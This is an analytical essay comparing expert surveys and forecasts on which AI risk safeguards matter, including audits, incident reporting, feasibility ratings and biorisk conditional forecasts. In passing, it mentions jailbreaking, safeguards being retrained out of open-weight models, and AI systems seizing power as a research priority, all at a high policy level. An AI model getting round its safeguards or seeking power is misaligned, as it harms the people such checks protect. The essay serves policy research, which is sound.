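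Whistleblower protection did well in the survey even though published proposals mention it far less often than audits. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a review of 13 documents that propose safeguards, found testing and auditing in 12 of them. That category made up 15 percent of all the measures collected, while whistleblower protection was one of the least mentioned. The review cautions that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is. Still, familiarity could explain some of the enthusiasm for audits, and is less likely to explain the support for whistleblower protection.

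### Effective against four risks, but supported by whom?

Every respondent rated all four risks, so the scores for audits, 79 percent for bias and 87 percent for weapons, reflect the whole panel rather than civil rights experts or weapons specialists alone. The 79 percent who said that audits would reduce bias were 60 of the 76 respondents, and only 14 of the 76 were experts in discrimination. The score could have been the same even if none of those 14 had agreed.

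The choices of ten measures come closer to showing what each group favoured, because the researchers broke them down by field. They charted each group's choices as a share of the whole panel, and the table below converts those shares into numbers of people. The last two rows show measures that missed the list of eight.

| Measure | AI safety (29) | Infrastructure (8) | Democracy (13) | Weapons risks (12) | Discrimination (14) | All (76) |
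|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | 22 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 49 |
| Incident reporting | 20 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 42 |
| Whistleblower protection | 15 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 41 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 15 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Risk-focused governance | 15 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 37 |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 16 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 34 |
| External assessment of testing | 12 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 34 |
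| Input and output filtering | 11 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 32 |
| Advanced information security | 15 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 31 |
| Research access for vetted outsiders | 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 27 |

Audits have the widest support. A majority of experts chose them in every field except democracy, where 6 of 13 did. The survey included a large number of AI safety experts, but audits would still rank first, with 63 percent, if each field counted equally. Whistleblower protection, risk assessments and incident reporting would follow at 52 or 53 percent each, too close to rank.

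Incident reporting has the highest effectiveness scores in the survey, and Uuk and colleagues describe it as highly regarded "across all expert groups". Yet only 3 of the 13 democracy experts included it in their lists of ten measures. They preferred risk assessments and whistleblower protection. Only one chose intolerable risk thresholds, compared with 16 of the 29 AI safety experts. The other 12 democracy experts did not consider thresholds a priority, but they did not necessarily oppose them, and may well have thought that thresholds would work against weapons.

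The two measures at the bottom of the table, information security and access for vetted outside researchers, appealed to different groups of experts. Seven of the eight infrastructure experts chose information security, but only 4 of the 27 experts in democracy and discrimination did. More than half of the democracy and discrimination experts chose researcher access, compared with 6 of the 29 AI safety experts and none of the infrastructure experts. Researcher access scored well for effectiveness, with at least 68 percent for every risk, a higher minimum than whistleblower protection had. It missed the list of eight because too few people included it in their ten choices. Excluding the AI safety experts, 45 percent of the panel chose it, which is above the 40 percent that all eight listed measures exceeded.

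The groups are so small that a few different respondents could have changed the results. If the 34 people who chose thresholds had been drawn at random from the panel, the chance that at most one was a democracy expert would have been about 0.3%. But across 27 measures and five fields, one result that unusual would not be very surprising.

The table also groups experts by field rather than by political interest. The breakdown is therefore modest evidence that people with different worries find audits worthwhile, but it does not show which organisations would support an audit law.

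### The missing companies and the missing costs

Only six respondents (7.9 percent) worked in industry, although industry made up 17.2 percent of the experts approached. About one in nine of the industry experts took part, compared with more than a quarter of the academics and the non-profit staff. Even on incident reporting, which had the highest agreement in the survey at 91 percent, seven people did not agree, and all six industry respondents could have been among them. In the 2023 survey, about half of the respondents worked at AI companies. Because the two panels differed in this way, their shared enthusiasm for audits and risk assessments is somewhat more persuasive, although both sets of researchers selected their experts partly through people they knew.

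Those who replied may also have been unusually worried. Uuk and colleagues suspect this of their AI safety experts, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar warning about people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk. Worry could make respondents more willing to give a plausible safeguard the benefit of the doubt, though it need not convince them that a particular one works.

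The survey was also hard work, because each person had to make 108 ratings and then choose a combination, during the August holidays. Another 29 people, more than a quarter of those who started, did not finish, and the researchers discarded their answers. The researchers suggest that the wide scope made some experts feel unqualified to cover everything. If so, the results may underrepresent specialists who were reluctant to guess about other fields, since respondents had to judge measures as different as filters against pathogens and audits against election interference.

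Respondents also had to judge very broad categories. Some told the researchers they wanted specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to design a new pathogen, or a small group retraining a model for malicious purposes. A filter on a company's servers might stop an amateur who relies on the public product but not a state that has stolen the weights, yet respondents had to average over both cases in a single score for "weapons risks".

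Finally, the survey left out costs. Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who agree a measure would work are not necessarily endorsing its adoption. An expert could rate intolerable risk thresholds as highly effective against weapons and still oppose a law that might suddenly halt a company's research. In a later survey, Schuett and colleagues found that respondents generally agreed that several parties should set thresholds together, but were divided on how to set them and on what role the amount of computing power used in training should play. The assumption of a competent regulator matters just as much for audits, which did far worse when other researchers asked experts whether a law requiring them was feasible and desirable.

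## Surveys that ask whether a law is feasible and desirable

In January and February 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, ran a Delphi study with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. Over three online rounds, the experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that mandatory audits were among the three least promising.

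### What RAND's panel favoured

The study was about catastrophic harms such as cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control, whereas the 2024 survey also covered bias and damage to democracy. The experts judged how well each category could encourage developers to act in ways that make a catastrophe less likely, for example through a legal duty or a reward. An expert could therefore think highly of a safeguard and still doubt that any law would get developers to use it properly.

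The panel rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the two most promising categories. It ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors lowest. It was unsure whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and by the end it had become more skeptical that most of them were feasible. It also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

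Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus on promising measures that don't need the federal government, and they expect any progress to come from states, industry and non-governmental groups. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* describes what businesses and civil society could do under existing law, such as using market pressure to reward safer developers.

Two simple incentives to disclose risks are bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report a flaw, and legal safe harbors, which protect researchers who test a system in good faith from being sued or banned for reporting what they find. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. They write that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and protections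 for ordinary computer security research, but that AI safety research did not yet have the same support in 2024. Romanosky and colleagues also suggest safe harbors and well-structured disclosure programs as near-term improvements.

Safe harbors and audits both help outsiders find dangers that a developer has missed or ignored. But a researcher with a safe harbor may have no more access to the model than a paying customer has, and the developer can usually decide what to do about the findings. An audit law would force the developer to give an auditor access, and might also force it to fix what the auditor found. RAND's panel may therefore have objected to compulsion, or doubted that compulsion would work, without thinking that outside scrutiny was a bad idea.

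With only 24 experts, each person's answer changes a result by about four percentage points. If the experts were a random sample of similar experts and 12 of them had favoured a category, the 95 percent interval for its true support would run from 31 to 69 percent. Small differences between the 11 categories would therefore mean little. The contrast between the best and worst categories is more credible because it follows a pattern. All three of the worst rely on government compulsion, and neither of the best two does.

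### What European experts wanted and what they expected

The European survey by Ojanen and colleagues helps to explain RAND's result because its panel rated desirability and probability separately. Of the 203 experts invited in April 2024, 22 answered the first round. Most respondents wanted robust global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only a minority expected it. Just under half thought severe restrictions on larger AI models were desirable, and fewer than one in seven expected them in the next few years.

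These deadlines probably account for part of the gap. An expert who thinks governments could agree on a strong treaty by 2035 should answer that one is unlikely by 2030. A question about whether a treaty is feasible, without a deadline, might get more hopeful answers.

Most of the panel thought it would be undesirable for EU regulation to drive companies and investors abroad, but only 19 percent thought this likely, and 46 percent thought it unlikely. By contrast, 81 percent expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

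Ojanen and colleagues think the idea of an AI race contributes to the gap. People who believe that strict rules would mean losing the race may stop seeing those rules as realistic, even if they want them. The researchers also mention an earlier Delphi study by Stahl and colleagues that found similar pessimism about desirable policies. In that study, however, formal regulation was among the least supported options, so experts who doubt that desirable policies are achievable don't always want binding rules.

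Most of the European panel opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. One member said that in Britain, AI companies had promised early access for testing and then failed to provide it. But Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the experts thought voluntary measures were more likely, given political realities.

The two panels may therefore have had similar expectations about politics, even though voluntary standards did well at RAND and self-regulation did badly in Europe. Someone who wants binding rules but expects only voluntary ones will answer differently when asked what governments should do than when asked which approach is promising. The panels also worked on different continents, and the European one had almost nobody from industry.

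### Why audits lead in one survey and trail in another

Third-party audits came close to the top in 2023 and were the most popular choice in 2024. The surveys differed in several ways at once:

| | Spring 2023 | August 2024 | Early 2025 (RAND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts judged | Whether developers should do it | Whether it would reduce four kinds of risk | Whether it is a promising way to prevent catastrophe, including its feasibility and desirability |
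| Who decides on an audit | The developer | The law | The law |
| Quality of execution | Left open | Assumed to be good | Part of what makes a law feasible |
| Panel | 51 experts, about half from AI companies | 76 experts, 8 percent from industry | 24 US-based experts |
| Result for audits | Joint third of 50 practices | Chosen most often of 27 measures | Among the three least promising of 11 categories |

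The best-supported explanation is that the surveys asked different questions. An expert can believe both that audits would reduce risk and that Congress will not require them. The European panel and the specialists in cancer data both gave split answers of this kind. Political feasibility is probably only part of the explanation, though, because RAND's panel was also unsure whether most of the categories were desirable.

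Some of that doubt may have been about making audits compulsory. The 2023 statement was that developers should commission audits, which leaves them free to choose the auditor and set the terms. A law has to specify which developers it covers, who may act as an auditor, how much of the model the auditor can see, and what happens if the model fails. Someone who supports audits in general may object to any of these details.

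RAND's own results support this explanation. Its list included both voluntary and mandatory safety standards, and the voluntary ones were among the best two categories while the mandatory ones were among the worst three. The same experts judged both, so differences between panels can't explain the contrast. The experts may have pictured different standards in each case, perhaps flexible ones written by engineers and rigid ones written by officials, but the obvious difference was legal force. Compulsion probably counted against audits too, though this is an inference.

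However, a legal requirement can't explain why RAND's result differs from the 2024 survey's, because the experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* also judged legally required audits and still rated them highly.

The assumption of good execution probably matters more here. It allowed the 2024 respondents to leave their doubts about auditors and regulators out of their ratings, but an expert judging whether a law is feasible has to include them.

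Suppose an expert thinks a good audit would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 30 percent, a bad one would achieve nothing, and only one audit in three would be good. Under the 2024 instructions, she had to imagine good audits, so she would rate audits as effective. Without those instructions, she would expect an audit law to cut the risk by only 10 percent, even if it were certain to pass. She might then prefer a cheaper measure without having changed her mind. The surveys fit this account, but they don't show how much of the difference it explains.

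There is less evidence that the choice of experts was responsible. The breakdowns by sector and field suggest that a different mix of the same kinds of people would have rated audits about the same in 2023 or 2024. RAND's panel might have included more people who had watched a federal agency struggle to write a rule, and they might be more skeptical, but this is conjecture.

RAND's panel met in January and February 2025 and grew more skeptical about feasibility over successive rounds. Political events may explain the shift, since Donald Trump became president on 20 January and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. But the feedback between Delphi rounds could have had the same effect on its own, if a few persuasive pessimists swayed the rest. The results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

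The European survey suggests that experts can be this pessimistic even without a hostile government. Its first round opened about a month after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, and its experts still expected much less than they wanted. The change of president may have made RAND's panel more pessimistic, but the panel might have doubted mandatory audits anyway.

Researchers could settle much of this by asking a single panel to rate voluntary and mandatory audits on separate scales for effectiveness, desirability and feasibility, and telling a randomly chosen half of the panel to assume competent auditors and regulators. They could then compare the two halves to see how much the assumption matters, and the two kinds of audit to see the effect of making audits mandatory.

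### How the weight on cost changes a ranking

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets policymakers choose how much practical obstacles should count. The results show how easily a ranking can change when cost is included. They don't show where audits should rank, because the researchers tested the method on harms that generative AI could cause through the media, such as political manipulation, and not on extreme risk.

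Members of the public suggested actions against each harm, including 31 against political manipulation, and rated how much they agreed with each action and how high a priority it was. The researchers, whose backgrounds include law, policy and journalism, scored each action's cost to whoever would have to carry it out, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), with 4 for "nonviable" actions, meaning those that were legally or technically infeasible. A language model rewrote stories about the harm as if a set of actions were in force, and a model aligned with the public's ratings then scored how much less serious the harm had become.

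The method gives each set of actions a total score:

*F* = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

Here *M* is the expected reduction in harm, *C* is the cost and *D* is the public's support. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each one counts. Since 31 actions can form more than two billion combinations, a computer searches for sets with high scores instead of trying them all.

Two of the actions against political manipulation show how the weights affect the ranking. A proposal for schools to strengthen digital literacy has a public support score of 18.04 and a cost of 3. A proposal for social media companies to give users more control over their newsfeeds has a support score of 14.66 and a cost of 1.75. If we leave out harm reduction and set *γ* to 1, the first scores 18.04 − 3*β* and the second scores 14.66 − 1.75*β*. Digital literacy ranks first when *β* is below about 2.7 and newsfeed control ranks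 first when it is above that, even though their support and cost scores haven't changed.

The full simulations showed a similar effect. When Barnett and colleagues weighted all three factors equally, only a few cheap and popular policies remained. When they gave priority to reducing harm, the list was long and varied. Mandatory audits could also rank low when feasibility gets a lot of weight, because they require much more from governments and companies than voluntary standards do.

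The "nonviable" grade also gives individual experts a lot of power, since an action received this grade, a 4, if any one of them considered it infeasible. Members of the public gave an average agreement score of 5.8 out of 7 to a proposal that governments should take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. It got a 4 for cost, and the researchers explain that punishing the spread of fake news would interfere with freedom of speech and of the press. That seems a good reason to mark a proposal down. But the experts agreed only moderately in their scoring, with an average kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a 4 may sometimes reflect one person's unusual opinion.

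### Whether feasibility should count

The case for counting feasibility is that legislators and campaigners have limited time, and a law that never passes prevents no harm. If an audit law has no chance in the next decade, a modest safe harbor for researchers would do more good. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the Delphi study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 categories of risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. If the panel is right, waiting five to ten years for Congress to act would be dangerous, which strengthens the case for smaller measures that can start now.

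The same forecast also makes it more harmful to give up on stronger measures. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, those experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and to governance actors, a group that includes governments and regulators. They were judging who should act, while RAND's panel was partly judging who would, so a low feasibility rating doesn't relieve a government of its responsibility.

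Someone deciding what to campaign for also needs to know how much a campaign could raise a law's chance of passing, which a feasibility rating doesn't show. Suppose a campaign could raise one law's chance from 5 to 15 percent, or another's from 90 to 92 percent. If both laws would reduce risk by the same amount, campaigning for the first would reduce expected risk five times as much, even though a panel would rate the second as far more feasible.

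Feasibility ratings also become outdated quickly. RAND published its results in March 2026, 13 months after the panel had finished. By then California had passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its implementation to affect AI governance around the world. The law is consistent with the RAND researchers' expectation that states would make progress, but it also shows that binding rules were more feasible in at least one state than a reader in 2026 might infer from the panel's ratings. The panel's doubts about Congress have held up better. In *The Myth of Inevitability* (November 2026), Rubenstein still argued that states had a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acted.

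Some obstacles to a law last longer than others. A constitutional protection for the press will probably outlast several governments, and a shortage of qualified auditors could take years to fix, but political support in a legislature can change at the next election. It makes sense to count lasting obstacles against a measure and to treat a judgement about political support as a forecast, with a date and a deadline.

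Low feasibility ratings can also be self-fulfilling. If funders and legislators read that mandatory audits are infeasible, they may put their money and time into voluntary standards. Then fewer people will train as auditors or draft a workable bill, and the next panel will have more reason to rate audits infeasible. There is no evidence that RAND's study has had this effect, but the study recommends concentrating on measures that can proceed without the federal government. Readers who follow that advice will have less time for federal legislation.

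Counting feasibility also makes it harder to tell whether experts' favourite measures have broad support. A law is politically feasible partly because powerful groups don't oppose it. Experts who expect AI companies to fight mandatory audits but accept voluntary standards will rate the audits lower and the standards higher. If the resulting list resembles the list of measures that industry accepts, that will be partly because the experts had already taken industry's views into account. The 2023 and 2024 rankings have less of this problem, because their questions were about what developers should do and what would reduce risk.

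Separate scores avoid much of this trouble. In ROMPER, another RAND method for expert panels, experts rate a policy's effectiveness and how readily it could be implemented. Researchers then summarise the ratings and the reasons for them in a profile of each policy. A legislator could use such a profile of mandatory audits to see whether the experts doubted that audits would work, that there would be enough auditors, or that Congress would pass the law. Each doubt calls for a different response, and only the first is a reason to drop the idea.

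## Estimates of risk reduction, and choices about where to add effort

A rating of "effective" or "promising" does not show how much risk a measure would remove. Researchers can estimate the amount with conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely an event is if a stated condition holds. They ask experts for the probability of a disaster without a safeguard, then with it. The difference is how much the experts think the safeguard would reduce the risk.

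The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* applies this method to epidemics. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

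### From 0.3 percent to 1.25 percent, and back to 0.4

The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.25 percent when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed that certain safeguards were in place.

The AI capability therefore adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them:

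(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 89 percent

A legislator could use estimates of risk reduction, unlike agreement scores, to compare the safeguards' benefits with their cost. Cutting the annual chance of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. If she thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that AI will reach this capability, the figure drops to at least 170, plus any deaths the safeguards would prevent if it doesn't.

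The 89 percent is only approximate, because each of the three medians may belong to a different expert. Here are three invented experts whose medians match the real ones:

| | Baseline risk | With the AI capability | With safeguards too | Added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.01% | 1.25% | 0.40% | 69% |
| Expert B | 0.30% | 0.50% | 0.35% | 75% |
| Expert C | 1.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% | 50% |
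| Median | 0.30% | 1.25% | 0.40% | 69% |

Subtracting the medians gives a risk reduction of 89 percent, although none of the three experts thinks the safeguards would remove more than 75 percent of the risk. It is safer to calculate the percentage reduction for each expert and then take the median.

A conditional forecast can also credit a safeguard with the effects of other measures. An expert who imagines that all the major economies have passed a biosecurity law may also assume that their governments take epidemics seriously in other ways, such as by funding laboratories better and developing vaccines faster. Her forecast of the risk will then fall by more than the law alone would justify.

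### What the safeguards package contains

The institute's list of key findings attributes the drop to 0.4 percent to "anti-jailbreaking measures", which stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules, and to a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen customers and orders. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, mentions only "LLM safeguards" and mandatory screening. But the condition that the experts considered also required frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights, so that nobody outside the developer could download and run them.

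Requiring closed weights is a much bigger demand than requiring protection against jailbreaks. A company can improve its filters without anyone else noticing, whereas a closed-weights rule would forbid some developers from releasing their models as they do now. In the 2023 survey of fifty practices, limits on open-sourcing got noticeably weaker agreement than "appropriate safety restrictions". Someone reading only the short version might conclude that experts expect measures that few people oppose to remove most of the added risk.

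The two model-side parts also depend on each other. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so jailbreak protection achieves little on an open model. Keeping the weights closed also achieves little if users can get the same help by jailbreaking the model on the developer's servers. The 0.85 points shouldn't be divided between the two parts, because each may do almost nothing alone and a great deal with the other. To rank safeguards like these, researchers would need each expert to make a forecast for every combination, which means eight forecasts for three safeguards and 1,024 for ten.

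Screening works at a different stage, when a would-be attacker tries to buy genetic material. It could stop someone who got help from an open model, a stolen one or no AI at all. TIME reported in July 2025 that the law did not require DNA companies to screen the sequences they receive. Screening is half of the package that lowered the forecast, but lists of practices for AI developers leave it out because the duty would fall on DNA companies.

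### How the forecasts have fared

Checking these forecasts against real epidemics would take far too long. At a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3 percent, compared with about 12 percent at a yearly risk of 1.25 percent. A decade without one would be likely under either estimate, so it would be only weak evidence for the lower one. Researchers therefore have to test the forecasters on related questions that can be answered sooner.

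The institute also asked when AI would match the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. The median respondent expected this after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

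The error matters because the median expert had said that this capability would raise the yearly risk to 1.5 percent, five times the baseline. TIME therefore reported in a headline that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely. But experts who expect a capability after 2030 and are told to imagine it in early 2026 are imagining much faster AI progress than they expected, and may raise their forecasts partly for that reason. When the capability arrives, they may instead decide that the test was easier, or less relevant to real attacks, than they had thought.

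A later survey suggests that something like this happened. Some time after August 2025, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median of 0.3 percent in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The fivefold increase did not appear, even though AI had passed the virology test by then and this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the figure. The comparison is loose, since the panel was different and AI companies had been adding safeguards in the meantime.

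The same panel predicted the result of a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks.

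| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Every group expected AI to help, and the superforecasters came closest to the actual figures. They may have allowed better for how often beginners fail, while virologists may have forgotten how hard they once found the work. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, but the groups kept the same order in more than 75 percent of the samples the researchers simulated from the answers.

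The trial does not rule out a real benefit from AI. Only nine people finished all three tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Their later analysis, which pooled the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval still included no effect.

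The result may also be out of date. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In one task, the novices had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling anything. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give. Poor manual skill was not the only obstacle, so a new trial could find a larger effect. Before this reanalysis, the forecasters had predicted that only 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026.

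The specialists underestimated AI's progress on a written test by years, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. Of the 65 panel members who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

All of this evidence is about the danger. Nobody has tested the drop from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, which is what matters for ranking measures. The trial ran with safeguards switched off and gave participants their materials, so it could not test whether filters or DNA screening would have stopped anyone. The 89 percent estimate remains a considered guess. It has some support from superforecasters, who predicted the trial's result more accurately and also expected the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially.

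### Forecasts for larger catastrophes

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is at the lower edge of extreme risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a far worse catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. These forecasts are also conditional, but on the speed of AI progress, so they might interest someone who wants to slow AI down. They can't be used to compare audits with incident reporting.

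Forecasters in the same survey gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

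The June 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compares two scenarios for each of 24 risks. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no new safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under each scenario. Such an outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions.

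| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, but each still had at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The drop tended to be larger for bigger risks. The researchers offer three possible reasons: experts may consider these risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or higher starting estimates may have more room to fall. The third reason can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for concentration of power started higher than the one for competition and fell less. But the ranges around the starting estimates overlap heavily, so this contrast is only suggestive.

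The study ranks risks, not measures, and the researchers did not tell the experts which policies the pragmatic mitigations included. They kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor the answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing regime. The researchers also did not ask which mitigations would work or how feasible they are. The results suggest that moderate effort would help but would not be enough, and they do not show where that effort should go.

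### Why the best measure may not need more money

To decide where to spend her next million dollars, a funder needs to know each measure's marginal priority, which is the value of adding effort to what others already do. Even perfect conditional forecasts would not give her this information.

In a simple model, accounting for current spending can reverse a ranking by importance. If each doubling of the money spent on a measure brings the same benefit, the total benefit is *w* ln *x*, where *x* is the amount spent and *w* is the measure's importance. The benefit of a little more money is the slope of that curve, *w*/*x*. If audits have an importance of 10 and already receive $100 million, another million adds about 0.1. If whistleblower protection has an importance of 2 and receives $5 million, another million adds nearly 0.4, so it is the better use of the money despite being less important.

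In this model, the best division of a fixed budget gives each measure a share proportional to its importance. People who want less spending on a measure may therefore still consider it the most important, but think it already gets more than its share.

### What AI safety leaders wanted in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on extreme risks, surveyed those due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The survey asked whether people tackling such risks should "on the current margin" direct more or fewer resources to each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more).

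Work on AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a dictatorship using AI to make itself permanent, had the strongest support. It averaged 0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Work on AI systems that seize power themselves averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on this danger, while those who expected that later leaned towards less. The negative average is compatible with continued concern, since work on this danger may already take up a large part of the field's resources.

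Respondents also chose, from a list of 14 fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular choices were advocacy, "policy and governance", advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent, or about nine of the 58 people who answered. If all 58 had picked three fields at random, about 12 would have chosen it, and nine would not be unusual. The survey is better evidence of enthusiasm for political work than of any turn against technical research. It also does not rank measures, because a vote for "policy and governance" could mean support for an audit law, a treaty or a pause in development.

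One respondent commented that they expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, so the extreme-risk community should spend less on it. This person could accept every number in the biorisk study and still rank its safeguards low. Another thought all the issues deserved far more support and answered mostly by how neglected each one was.

Others probably read the question differently. A critic suggested that some attendees had assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one cause means less for another, while others had assumed a growing one and voted for more of nearly everything. Averaging their votes combines answers to two different questions. The organisers could have avoided this by giving each respondent 100 points to divide.

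The same critic's more serious objection was that the organisers had chosen people largely because they already shared a set of views. The organisers' reading list included several widely read memos that urged more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The attendees then said they wanted more work on it, and the results were presented as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic estimated that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and extreme risk.

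One of the organisers accepted that the summit selected for a certain outlook, which seemed fair for an event about extreme risk, and that some people had read the agenda and memos before answering. But the organiser thought these documents had less influence than the critic implied, because attendees' own votes soon determined which memos got attention, some memos the organisers had first highlighted did poorly, and many people had probably answered before reading any of them. The organiser also said that existing disagreements about resources had partly prompted the survey.

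The reply is reasonable about the memos, but it leaves the objection about how attendees were selected mostly unanswered. If the attendees direct much of the field's money and staff, the survey is still a fair guide to where those resources may go next, whether or not they are right. But it is poor evidence of what experts in general would recommend, and it contains almost nothing about what civil rights groups, companies or security agencies would support.

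### The 2022 survey of 53 goals, and the effect of broad support

The 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities came closer to ranking individual proposals. It covered "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of AI accidents but less specific than a particular project. An equivalent in global health is developing cheaper malaria vaccines. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the work. The researchers invited 229 people they believed knew about AI governance from a longtermist viewpoint, which gives great weight to future generations, and 107 (47 percent) replied. The panel was larger than those of the 2023 and 2024 surveys but was similarly biased towards people who already worried about extreme risk.

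Readers at first had to request access to the folder of results. Rethink Priorities later opened it to anyone with the link, but still expects readers to follow a policy on sharing its contents. Outsiders therefore have less opportunity to criticise this ranking in public than they had with the survey of fifty practices.

A bigger problem is that the survey took place in October and November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a major political issue. Even if audits keep reducing risk for years, a judgement that they need more money can become false as soon as a large funder or a government starts supporting them.

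Support from other groups lowers the value of extra work on a measure, so a ranking by marginal priority will tend to overlap little with a list of consensus measures, even if those measures reduce risk the most. A ranking by feasibility has the opposite bias, toward measures that already have broad support.

But every group may approve of incident reporting while nobody drafts the bill, pays for the database or persuades a committee to hold a hearing. The simple model above also assumes that each extra dollar does less than the one before, which is often untrue of legislation. A campaign may be nine-tenths complete and have achieved nothing until the remaining work gets the law passed. A funder who drops a measure because it already has many supporters could therefore be withdrawing just before the vote.

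## What ethics, industry and security groups ask for
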